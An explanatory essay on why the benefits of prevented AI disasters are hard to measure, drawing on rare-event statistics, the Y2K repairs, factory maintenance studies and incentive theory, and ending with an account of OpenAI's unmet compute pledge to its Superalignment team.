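# Why the benefits of averted AI disasters are hard to measure, and how that shapes budgets and priorities at AI companies

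## Why a prevented disaster leaves no record

Companies that build large AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have to divide limited money, staff and compute (the computing power used to train, study and run their systems). Some goes to capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, and some to safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause harm. Capability research produces visible results. Soon after finishing a model, a company can publish its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing and comparing AI systems, and revenue may follow within months. The benefit of successful safety research is harm that does not happen, so there is no incident to report.

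Managers do not always underfund safety work when its benefits are hard to measure. Before the year 2000, governments and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers against a danger that nobody could measure, and people still argue about how large it was. Competition might also lead companies to underfund safety work, even if everyone could measure its results perfectly.

### Averted harm as a difference

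Averted harm is the harm that would have occurred without some action and did not occur because of it. It is the difference between two outcomes:

averted harm = harm without the action − harm with the action

The benefit of a precaution is the harm that would have happened without it minus the harm that happened with it. Once somebody has acted, people can observe only the second amount and must estimate the first. If a company holds a model back for a month to fix a flaw that would have helped hackers get into hospital networks, and no hospital suffers an attack, the harm with the delay is zero. Without the delay, attacks might have crippled ten hospitals, or none, since perhaps no hacker would have found the flaw.

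Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put this idea into mathematics. They compare what a person got from an action with what she would have got from a default action, such as a placebo, and they measure both in utility U, a number for how good the outcome is for her. The benefit of the action is the expected value of

max{0, U(actual outcome) − U(outcome under the default)}

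and the harm is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Averted harm is a benefit in this sense.

Richens and colleagues give a medical example of what even a very good experiment can fail to reveal. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. One drug cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. A second drug cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent, so 80 percent again survive. Even a trial with a million patients would find the same survival rate for both. But the first drug harms nobody, while with the second, one patient in ten dies who would have recovered without treatment. The second drug offsets these deaths by saving 40 percent of patients from the disease, compared with 30 percent for the first. To tell the drugs apart, a researcher would need to know how the same patient fares with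 and without treatment, and nobody can observe both. Richens and colleagues explain that the researcher therefore needs a causal model, an account of how the treatment and the disease work, in addition to data.

A drug trial can measure a drug's average effect because some of the patients go without it. An AI company has no such comparison group. OpenAI, for example, can't be compared with a second OpenAI that released the same models in the same months without any safety staff. A rival company is a poor substitute because it has different models, customers and luck. The estimated value of a company's safety work also depends on the baseline. Comparing it with no safety work at all could give a very different value from comparing it with what competitors would have done in the company's place.

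### The arithmetic of rare disasters

When a harm is common, statisticians can partly make up for the missing record of prevented cases by comparing large groups. Cars, for example, crash often enough to compare one fleet with another. The disasters that most worry AI safety researchers are hopefully too rare for such comparisons.

Count experience in company-years, one company operating for one year, and suppose that five companies have each gone three years without a disaster. That makes 15 company-years. Let h be the hazard rate, the probability per year that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. If h is constant and the companies are independent of one another, the chance of getting through n company-years with no disaster is about e^(−hn). To find the highest hazard rate that still fits the clean record, set that chance at 5 percent, the usual threshold:

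e^(−hn) = 0.05, so hn ≈ 3, so h ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, n company-years without a disaster exclude, at 95 percent confidence, only annual risks above about 3/n. Fifteen such company-years therefore exclude only risks above about 20 percent a year. If every company ran a 15 percent risk of disaster each year, which most people would call reckless, the industry would still get through those fifteen company-years unharmed about one time in ten.

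Lower rates are even harder to tell apart. The chance of fifteen company-years without a disaster is 74 percent at a rate of 2 percent a year, and 86 percent at a rate of 1 percent. After fifteen such company-years, someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should give the lower one a probability of 54 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent would take 300 company-years without a disaster.

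And a manager deciding on a budget wants to know something more demanding, namely whether a particular safety measure lowered the rate. Suppose that it halved the rate, from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, and that an experimenter could give the measure to some companies and withhold it from others. She accepts a 5 percent chance of announcing an effect where there is none (5 percent significance), and she wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80 percent power). The standard formula for the size of each group is

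n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 + 0.01) / (0.02 − 0.01)²

1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. The noise term is 0.02 + 0.01, because the variance of a yearly count of rare events is roughly equal to the rate itself. The divisor is the square of the effect she is looking for, 0.01. This gives 7.84 × 0.03 / 0.0001, or about 2,350 company-years in each group. With ten companies in each group, the experiment would last about 235 years.

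During those years, the companies without the measure would suffer about 47 disasters, and the companies with it about 24. For any measure that halves a small rate p, the formula reduces to n ≈ 47/p. If disasters are rarer, the experiment takes longer, but the unprotected group still suffers about 47 of them before the result is clear, and nobody would let the experiment continue to that point.

These calculations also make the evidence look stronger than it is. AI companies copy one another's methods, so one company's year without a disaster is not independent of another's. Each generation of models can do things the last could not, so a quiet year with an old model is weak evidence about a new one. Other dangerous industries partly address these problems by studying near misses, which are events that could have led to serious harm but did not.

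### The preparedness paradox

People have no comparison case and too few disasters to estimate the risk from, so they judge the danger by how things turned out. The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a danger minor because preparation kept the damage small.

The economist Alex Tabarrok calls this the prophet's paradox. In a Marginal Revolution blog post of that name, which came from his work on pandemics, he asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg. A critic of his paper had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as an example of a disaster that never came. But governments had responded with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to reduce the chemicals that destroy ozone, and Tabarrok counts the treaty among the reasons the disaster never came. He thinks this pattern leads politicians to plan for responding to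 emergencies, because that is how they earn rewards. For example, the British inquiry into Covid-19 found that officials had planned to cope with the impact of a disease rather than to prevent its spread.

Some of this hindsight is reasonable, because a quiet outcome is evidence that the danger was small, though weaker evidence than it feels like. Suppose someone thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that precautions would stop a real one 70 percent of the time. Since an imaginary danger always ends quietly, after a quiet outcome she should put the chance that it was imaginary at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.35), or 59 percent. If she thinks the precautions would stop a real danger 99 percent of the time, her estimate should barely rise above 50 percent. So the better the precautions, the less a quiet outcome can show about whether they were necessary.

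### The Year 2000 repairs

Few arguments of this sort have involved as much money as the one over the Year 2000 computer repairs. In the 1960s, when storage was expensive, programmers wrote years with two digits, and a program that reads "00" may treat it as 1900. It can then make mistakes when sorting records by date, checking whether a card or a medicine has expired, or calculating someone's age. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) explains that this error differed from earlier software errors because it could make very many systems fail at the same time.

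Even the amount people spent preparing for Y2K is uncertain, though spending should be easier to measure than the benefits. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, cites 12 billion Australian dollars for Australia and as much as 500 billion US dollars for the world. Thomas gives 300 to 500 billion for the world but warns that the evidence is poor. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body backed by the United Nations, estimated that private organisations had spent 200 billion. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) gives 100 billion for the United States alone.

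Little happened when 1 January 2000 came. The Senate committee knew of hundreds of computer problems, but none had caused serious disruption. Thomas's list of failures ranges from a video shop in New York State that billed a customer $91,250 for a film apparently a hundred years overdue to reported shutdowns of 15 nuclear reactors. One of the most serious failures was discovered only because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. A pathology computer system at nine hospitals had been miscalculating women's dates of birth since January, and more than 150 pregnant women had received wrong test results.

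Defenders of the Year 2000 repairs have some evidence of a kind that is rarely available for prevention. Engineers could set a machine's clock forward and see what happened, which came close to showing how that machine would have behaved without repairs. A Swedish nuclear utility tried this in mid-1998, and the reactor shut down. Chrysler tried it at an assembly plant, and the security system locked up, so nobody could get in or out. Thomas, who reports both cases, ran Year 2000 services at the consultancy Deloitte and so has an interest in defending the repairs, but these test results do not depend on his judgement.

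The tests don't show how much harm would have followed. A reactor that shuts itself down is more a nuisance than a danger, and Chrysler would presumably have had the doors forced open. Tests also found nothing wrong with a great deal of equipment. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers. Only about 83 used dates, and about three of those (4 percent) had a fault.

The sceptics' evidence comes from people who did little to prepare. Three weeks before 1 January 2000, Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, described his surprise that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, did nothing. In 1996 the possibility of chaos had been one of his reasons for buying a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well. But when Cambridge University, where he taught, checked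 systems across its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, it found no bug that would have seriously hurt its operations, even if ignored until January. Some scanners and other major equipment would have failed without new software, but the manufacturers had already supplied it.

Quiggin makes the argument by comparing countries. Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year. Little went wrong in Italy either, or in the small firms and schools that had made no preparations. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent on preparations was wasted, and that outside a few critical systems people should have followed a policy of "fix on failure", which means repairing things only after they break.

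Italy is not a proper control group, because it also spent money on repairs. Thomas reproduces figures from the cooperation centre that divide each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a crude stand-in for its number of computers. They come to about $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Late starters also got more for their money, because automatic tools cut the price of repairs from one or two dollars per line of code in 1996 to a few cents within a few years. Suppliers, meanwhile, had corrected equipment that they sold all over the world. Economists call this an externality, an effect on people other than the one who decides. It helped the Italians, but it makes averted harm harder to measure because the comparison group also benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

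Quiggin replies that if a country could wait and benefit from the work of others, Australia should have waited too. That is a fair criticism of the Australian budget, but not every country could have waited, because some had to do the work first.

Records of the outcomes are also unreliable. According to the Senate committee, 32 governments, including those of Australia, Britain and Germany, officially reported no Y2K incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's chairman, Bob Bennett, attributed this to embarrassment, saying in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that it had led many people to keep quiet.

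Still, the sceptics are right about much of this. Successful repairs and an exaggerated danger both lead to a quiet outcome, but where people repaired little and January was quiet anyway, exaggeration is the simpler explanation. Around the end of 1998, analysts projected that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other machines, would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. Thomas accepts that consultants and suppliers with something to sell had exaggerated the threat, and Quiggin would have approved of a vigorous effort on critical systems. They disagree mostly about the rest, the office computers, fax machines and small businesses, where the spending is hard to defend.

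Nobody can now determine how much danger the critical systems were in. In July 1998 Anderson put the chance of serious disruption at a national level at perhaps 5 percent, which he meant only as an order of magnitude. A 5 percent risk passes without disaster nineteen times out of twenty, even if nobody does anything about it. Because the year 2000 came only once, the quiet January is consistent with both his estimate and one ten times lower, even though the two would justify very different budgets.

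Hardly anyone tried to work out afterwards whether the Y2K repairs had been worth the money. Australia's official account of its programme ran to 17 pages and did not weigh benefits against costs. *A precautionary tale* (2002), in the journal *Futures*, notes how little discussion there was and reports that the usual justification was wanting to be on the safe side. In *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a columnist for programmers in *Communications of the ACM* suspected that 99 percent of the repair money was well spent, but gave no figures to support this. A quarter of a century later, Quiggin found in *Y2K* that almost nobody had changed their mind.

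Oddly, this ignorance led to more spending. National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a study of the US Air Force's preparations, describes staff who could not quantify the risk and senior leaders who therefore refused to accept any. One unit spent months on an inventory that included checking whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was ready for the year 2000. Quiggin attributes this caution to fear of blame. An official who argued for waiting would get little thanks for being right and a lot of trouble, possibly in court, if something broke. Arguing for repairing everything was safe, because the official could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Auditors added to the pressure. Thomas recalls that by 1997 most audit firms had told clients they would need certified systems to get their accounts approved.

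People may spend too much or too little on a danger that nobody can measure. Which they do depends a good deal on who would take the blame if things went wrong, and on whether someone whose approval is needed insists on precautions. The Year 2000 problem also had a known deadline, while AI companies have no such date to work toward.

### Scoring a capability gain

The formula that called for 2,350 company-years gives a much friendlier answer for a benchmark. Suppose that an old model solves 50 percent of a certain type of task and a new model solves 60 percent. For the same significance and power, each model has to attempt

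7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 384 tasks

where 0.25 and 0.24 are the variances, p(1 − p), for success rates of 50 and 60 percent. A developer can run several hundred short tasks in parallel, often within a day, and run them again next week on the next version. Failing a task hurts nobody. The comparison case is there too: the old model is still on the server, and both models can attempt exactly the same tasks. The score may still mislead, since a benchmark can contain faulty questions or questions that a model has already met in training. But managers have it in front of them when they decide who gets the compute.

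## Why prevention loses to production: a factory study

Factory managers had a similar problem long before AI companies did. They could count the units they produced each day, but not the breakdowns that maintenance had prevented. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) tries to explain why firms neglect maintenance, training and the repair of faulty processes even when the returns are high. The two MIT researchers had spent a decade on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors. The title comes from a remark an engineer at a car company made to them.

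### How a factory gets stuck

In the study's model, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much usable output each hour yields. Capability grows slowly as people find and remove the causes of defects, and it declines as machines age and procedures go out of date. Senior managers set a target, and output usually falls short of it.

Managers can close the gap by pressing people to work longer hours, which Repenning and Sterman call the Work Harder loop. It works at once, but output stays higher only as long as the overtime lasts. In the Work Smarter loop, managers instead have people improve the process. An hour spent removing the cause of a defect raises the yield of every later hour. But the gain takes months for a simple machine and can take years for something as complicated as product development, and some attempts fail.

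Both loops draw on the same hours. Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, they can find more time for production only by cutting the time set aside for improvement. This raises output again (the Shortcuts loop), and for a while it seems to do no harm, because a machine that missed its service this week still runs. Then capability falls, the gap reopens, managers press harder and workers cut still more maintenance. This cycle, called the Reinvestment loop, can also build capability, since a plant that improves its process frees time for further improvement, but in most of the organisations in the study it reduced capability. Repenning and Sterman call the result the capability trap.

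Suppose a team spends 36 hours a week on production and 4 on maintenance, and makes ten units per production hour, or 360 a week. If it drops maintenance and spends all 40 hours on production, it makes 400. If capability then falls by 2 percent a week, output is back below 360 six weeks later, and after half a year it is about 237. A manager judged on her first month would look successful. If she restarted maintenance after half a year, output would first drop further, to about 213, because production would lose four hours a week before any machine ran better. The simulations in the paper show the same pattern, in which working harder improves performance at first and worsens it later, while working smarter does the reverse.

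### Two programmes under one manager

The model grew out of a field study of a US carmaker's electronics division. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes the study in detail. Repenning and Sterman picked one improvement programme that had succeeded dramatically and one that had mostly failed, both led by the same general manager. They drew on 64 interviews with 56 people, from executives to machine operators, along with company records and observation of the work.

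The successful programme aimed to shorten the time it took to make a part. Before it began, managers rated line supervisors every day on units produced per worker. A supervisor with a target of 200 packed exactly 200. Many supervisors kept secret stocks of half-finished parts so that their machines would always look busy. When the general manager's team followed a sample product through a plant, they found that it took 18 days to make and that workers were adding value to it for 0.5 percent of that time. The general manager had every plant calculate this percentage. Between 1988 and 1995, the average production time fell from about 15 days to less than one. The division no longer needed two of the five new plants it had planned, which saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

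The company promoted him, and he tried to do the same for product development, asking for 50 percent more throughput in two years. Engineers were supposed to document each design and put it on a "bookshelf" for others to reuse. But an engineer who skipped the documentation finished her own project sooner and made more work for later projects. Deadlines stayed the same, and one engineer said that missing a product launch was the only thing "they shoot you for". None of the engineers interviewed thought that the programme had materially changed their job.

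Repenning and Sterman attribute the different results mainly to delay. Making a part never took more than a month, so the plants saw gains early, when little else had changed that could explain them. Developing a product took over three years, during which the technology, the staff and the competition all changed. They predict that an organisation is more likely to fall into the trap if improvements take longer to show results, if more changes in the meantime, and if its people and machines have less slack.

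This is a plausible reading of two cases, but the same two cases produced the theory, so they can't also test it. The interviews took place after both programmes had ended, when everyone knew how they had turned out. The development programme's engineers also did not at first have computers powerful enough for the new design software, which alone might have caused the programme to fail.

A maintenance programme at the chemical company Du Pont came closer to a test. A 1991 study found that Du Pont spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, per dollar of plant value, than the industry's leaders, while its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Its mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. A team turned a model of this problem into a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and saw years of consequences in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average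 of 20 percent at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants were not randomly assigned, so those with keener managers may have joined first.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, later used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, which managers tolerated because they had seen costs rise in the game too. Pump failures then fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. Members of one team had known for eight years how to stop the refinery burning off butane. When the team did it, the job took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

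The programme at Du Pont succeeded, but company-wide cost cuts later weakened it. A member of the modelling team had predicted that once the problems went down, managers would take people off the work and the problems would come back. This is the preparedness paradox on a small scale, except that a plant's managers will see the breakdowns return.

### Why managers blamed the workers

Repenning and Sterman argue that managers failed to notice the trap, even after years, because they learned the wrong lesson from experience. A manager who finds a pile of defective parts sees the worker standing next to it, but the maintenance that would have prevented the defects may have been skipped months earlier. People tend to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. So the manager decides that the workers are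 lazy and puts pressure on them.

The pressure then seems to confirm the manager's belief that workers were slacking. Suppose a plant needs six more productive hours per person each week. Workers find two of them by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and the other four by skipping training and maintenance. The manager sees the extra output but not where the hours came from, so he concludes that each worker had been wasting six hours a week, three times the true figure. When production later falls because of the missed maintenance, he assumes they have started slacking again.

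Workers add to the confusion by hiding their shortcuts to avoid punishment. At the carmaker, engineers called the weekly progress review the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule. When managers discover the deception, they take it as further proof that workers are undisciplined and monitor them more. The manager who ran the product development programme blamed its failure on Western culture and thought Japanese and German engineers were more disciplined. The engineers mostly agreed that the new process was good but complained that they had no time to follow it.

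Accounting and promotion also encourage managers to fix problems rather than prevent them. Faulty parts have a book value, so a manager can easily calculate what repairing them is worth, but a defect that never occurred does not appear in the accounts. A troubled project gets attention when it is three months from launch, but a chief engineer described colleagues telling a team thirty months from launch to "quit crying and get on with it". Firms then promote the people who rescue late projects, and those people favor others like themselves.

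Poor measurement of prevention was therefore only part of the problem. Managers also had an excellent daily measure of output, which rose whenever they shifted effort from prevention to production.

### Rewarding what can be measured

The managers in these factories misunderstood what was happening. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask what an employer should do if she understands the situation perfectly but can measure only part of the work. Their example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but don't measure curiosity or creative thinking, which a teacher with a large bonus at stake may therefore neglect.

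In their model an employee puts effort t₁ into a task that the employer can measure and t₂ into one that she can't. She sees only a signal x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ², and pays a wage of αx + β. The fixed part is β, and α is the weight of the reward. The employee dislikes risk to a degree r, and he does some of both tasks even without a bonus. The best weight is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

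B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the employee's cost of extra effort on a task rises as he does more of that task. C₁₂, the cross-cost, measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. The formula follows from their general solution for many tasks when the noise in the measure of t₂ becomes infinite.

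The numerator is the employer's net gain from one more unit of measured effort. That unit is worth B₁, but it takes C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort away from the other task, each worth B₂. The denominator reflects the cost of risk. A bonus based on a noisy measure makes the employee's income depend partly on luck, and the employer has to compensate him for that.

Let both tasks be equally valuable (B₁ = B₂ = 1), and set C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ² to 1 as well. If the tasks do not interfere with each other, the cross-cost is zero and the best weight is 1/2. With a cross-cost of 0.8, it is

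α = (1 − 0.8) / (1 + 1 − 0.64) = 0.2 / 1.36 ≈ 0.15

The measured task is as valuable as before, and the employer measures it equally well. But she should cut the reward for it by more than two thirds, because each extra unit of effort on it now reduces effort on the unmeasured task by 0.8 units. If the unmeasured task were worth 1.25 instead of 1, the best reward would be zero.

An employer who overlooked the unmeasured task might leave the weight at 0.50. If the cost terms stay constant and the employee was doing enough unmeasured work to start with, measured effort rises by about 1.39 units and unmeasured effort falls by 1.11, so she gains 0.28. But his wage has to cover another 0.35 for the cost of his effort and 0.13 for the added risk, so she would have done better with no bonus.

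Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They think this is why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, since a builder rushing to earn it might stop taking care. The employer can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong rewards only to the first.

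The theory therefore doesn't imply that employers will neglect whatever they can't measure. A well-informed employer who cares about prevention would weaken the rewards for output or exempt some people from them. The carmaker did the opposite when it asked for improvement but punished every missed target.

### Voters reward relief

Voters also decide whom to reward, and there are far more data on them than on one carmaker. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether Americans reward a president's party for preparing for natural disasters or only for paying out money afterwards. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal disaster spending and of damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. Their data cover all 3,141 US counties except those in Alaska. Their regressions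 compare each county with itself over time and control for anything that affected the whole country in a particular year.

An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or one vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes, even when a project began and ended within a single presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

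Healy and Malhotra estimated the effect of preparedness spending by relating the damage in a county to the spending there over the previous two election cycles. A 1 percent increase in spending ($6.7 million) reduced damage by 0.105 percent ($49.4 million), which is $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in one four-year cycle. The spending also reduces damage in later cycles, but those benefits are worth less because flood defences wear out and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Assuming 6 percent wear and 4 percent interest a year, they put the total return at about $15 per dollar.

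That figure is an average over past projects. The next project would probably return less, because governments tend to do the most urgent ones first. The estimate's standard error also implies a wide range for the one-cycle return, from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, though even the low end would have covered the cost.

Voters may have ignored preparedness because they couldn't see the floods it had prevented. Healy and Malhotra list this among the possible explanations but report no direct test of it, and one of their results suggests another. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for shared relief such as clearing debris, which anyone could see. Nearly all preparedness spending is shared too, so voters may have ignored it partly because they prefer to receive money themselves.

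Attention also matters, and it fades. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 percent of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named hurricane protection as their top concern, although that question was narrower. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an exception. Passengers see it every time they fly, and the government may have spent too much on it.

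### What carries over to AI companies

An AI company is more like the carmaker's product development than its assembly lines. Safety research can take years to produce results, and in that time the models, the staff and the competitors all change. The company also has little slack, because capability teams can use any compute that safety teams give up. Repenning and Sterman expect the trap under these conditions, and the general manager's second programme in their study suggests that a sympathetic boss isn't enough to avoid it.

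The factory comparison works best for everyday faults. If a chatbot invents legal cases, or a coding assistant deletes the wrong files, it will probably do so again. Users complain, some leave, and engineers spend their time on repairs instead of new features. A company that does too little to prevent such faults eventually suffers the consequences, much as a factory does. The company can also count the faults before and after a change.

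The managers at Lima had more than 640 broken pumps to learn from in a single year, but managers may never get such evidence about catastrophes. A company that skips a precaution against a rare disaster gets its product out sooner and sees no drop in output that would warn its managers. If the disaster does happen, it may be too large for anyone to treat as a lesson. A game like Du Pont's could not replace the missing evidence very well either. Its designers took their delays and costs from real plants, while the designers of a game about AI catastrophes would have to guess the most important numbers.

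Healy and Malhotra's method would not help either, because it relies on storms and floods being common. Even where they could estimate the benefit of preparedness, preparedness did not win anyone votes.

An AI company can divide the jobs, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest, by giving safety researchers their own team and not judging them on product launches. That protects the researchers' time, but the person who allocates compute between teams usually still answers for revenue and release dates.

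The largest difference is who bears the loss. The carmaker and the refinery were hurting themselves, so they gained as soon as their managers understood the problem. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so its managers could understand the risk perfectly and still spend less on prevention than those people would want. An employer can also reduce the bonuses she pays her own staff, but she can't control what customers and investors reward. If she delays a launch, a competitor may take the business.

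## OpenAI's pledge of compute and the standing of its safety staff

In July 2023 OpenAI gave its long-term safety research to a separate team, set a four-year deadline and promised a fixed share of compute for the work. This was close to the remedy that Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest. The team lasted about ten months, and people who knew its work say it never received anything near that share.

OpenAI could have measured the compute it gave the team quite easily, because a company can log every hour that its chips run and who is using them. So the promise can't have failed only because nobody could measure the disasters that the team might one day prevent.

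### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the Superalignment team on 5 July. OpenAI thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. Companies train chatbots partly by having people judge the answers, and people can't reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are. The team was supposed to build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the automated researcher's work on this problem. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems follow human intent.

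OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Leike called this "not a small amount" in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The pledge was unclear about which compute it covered. "Secured to date" seems to limit it to the chips that OpenAI had bought or contracted for by July 2023. But the longer version of the sentence adds "over the next four years", which could refer to when OpenAI would use the compute or when it would secure it. The South China Morning Post described the compute as what OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips that the company did not yet have.

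The timing of the pledged compute was vague too. For the Fortune magazine investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One of them said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

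An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured chips that deliver 100 units of compute a year, and that its total compute then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800 units. The table shows how many units the pledge would provide under each of four readings.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
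| 20% of all the compute OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| 20% of the 2023 compute each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 compute each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2% of the 2023 compute for three years, then 14% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The work would get fifteen times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. Under the last reading, OpenAI could give the work 2 percent in the first year and truthfully say it was keeping its promise, and nobody could prove otherwise before July 2027.

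It was also unclear who would get the compute. The summary at the top of *Introducing Superalignment* mentions the new team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, and most people concluded that the compute was for the team. But the main text dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It calls the team the company's "chief basic research bet" but says OpenAI expects many other teams to contribute.

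In the summer of 2024, after US senators asked whether it would honour the pledge, OpenAI described it even more broadly than before. The company said it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to "AI safety" over several years. It said the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than one team, and that it was still upholding it.

The original text does say that many teams would contribute, as this answer claims, but the pledge was for superintelligence alignment, not AI safety in general. The announcement described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on making current models like ChatGPT safer. If that existing work counts towards the 20 percent, the company could meet much of its pledge with work it needed to do anyway to sell its products. The answer to the senators also left out how much compute safety work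 had received so far.

### Ten months of quarterly budgets

OpenAI allocated its compute through a budget that it reassessed every quarter. According to Kahn, the Superalignment team got its share through this ordinary process, and all his sources agreed that it was never close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn, and OpenAI did not comment.

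In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. One source said that the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

A four-year pledge is hard to fit into quarterly budgets. Under the table's second reading, OpenAI must give the work 80 units of compute in total. That is 80 percent of the company's compute in the first year but only 10 percent in the fourth, because the company's compute has grown eightfold. A manager who is short of chips this quarter can therefore argue, with some justification, that the pledge will be easier to meet later. But the team had set itself four years to solve the problem, and research often builds on earlier results, so compute that arrives in the fourth year can't fully replace what the researchers lacked in the first.

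A more precise figure appeared two years later, in April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes its main subject as whether people close to Altman trusted him. The investigation also found that the team had received 1 to 2 percent of compute, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary on the programmers' news site daily.dev. This second-hand figure is consistent with what Kahn's sources told him, though some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. The summary also leaves unclear whether the percentage refers to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or to everything it was running at the time. The same allocation would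 be a smaller share of what it was running, since the company was growing.

In November 2023, four months after the announcement, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, though he formally left the company only in May 2024. Kahn's sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments about compute.

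Five of the sources said the team's difficulties worsened after this crisis. Another disagreed, saying the team had lacked compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if the team was short of compute all along and even shorter after Sutskever stopped working.

In May 2024 Sutskever left, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing, and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe.

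Some people defended the new arrangement. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considers the case for moving the researchers into OpenAI's broader research arm, while accepting that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model may find out sooner what it can do and have more influence over it. But they may also end up spending their time on whatever the next release needs, which a separate team is supposed to prevent.

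### The people who left

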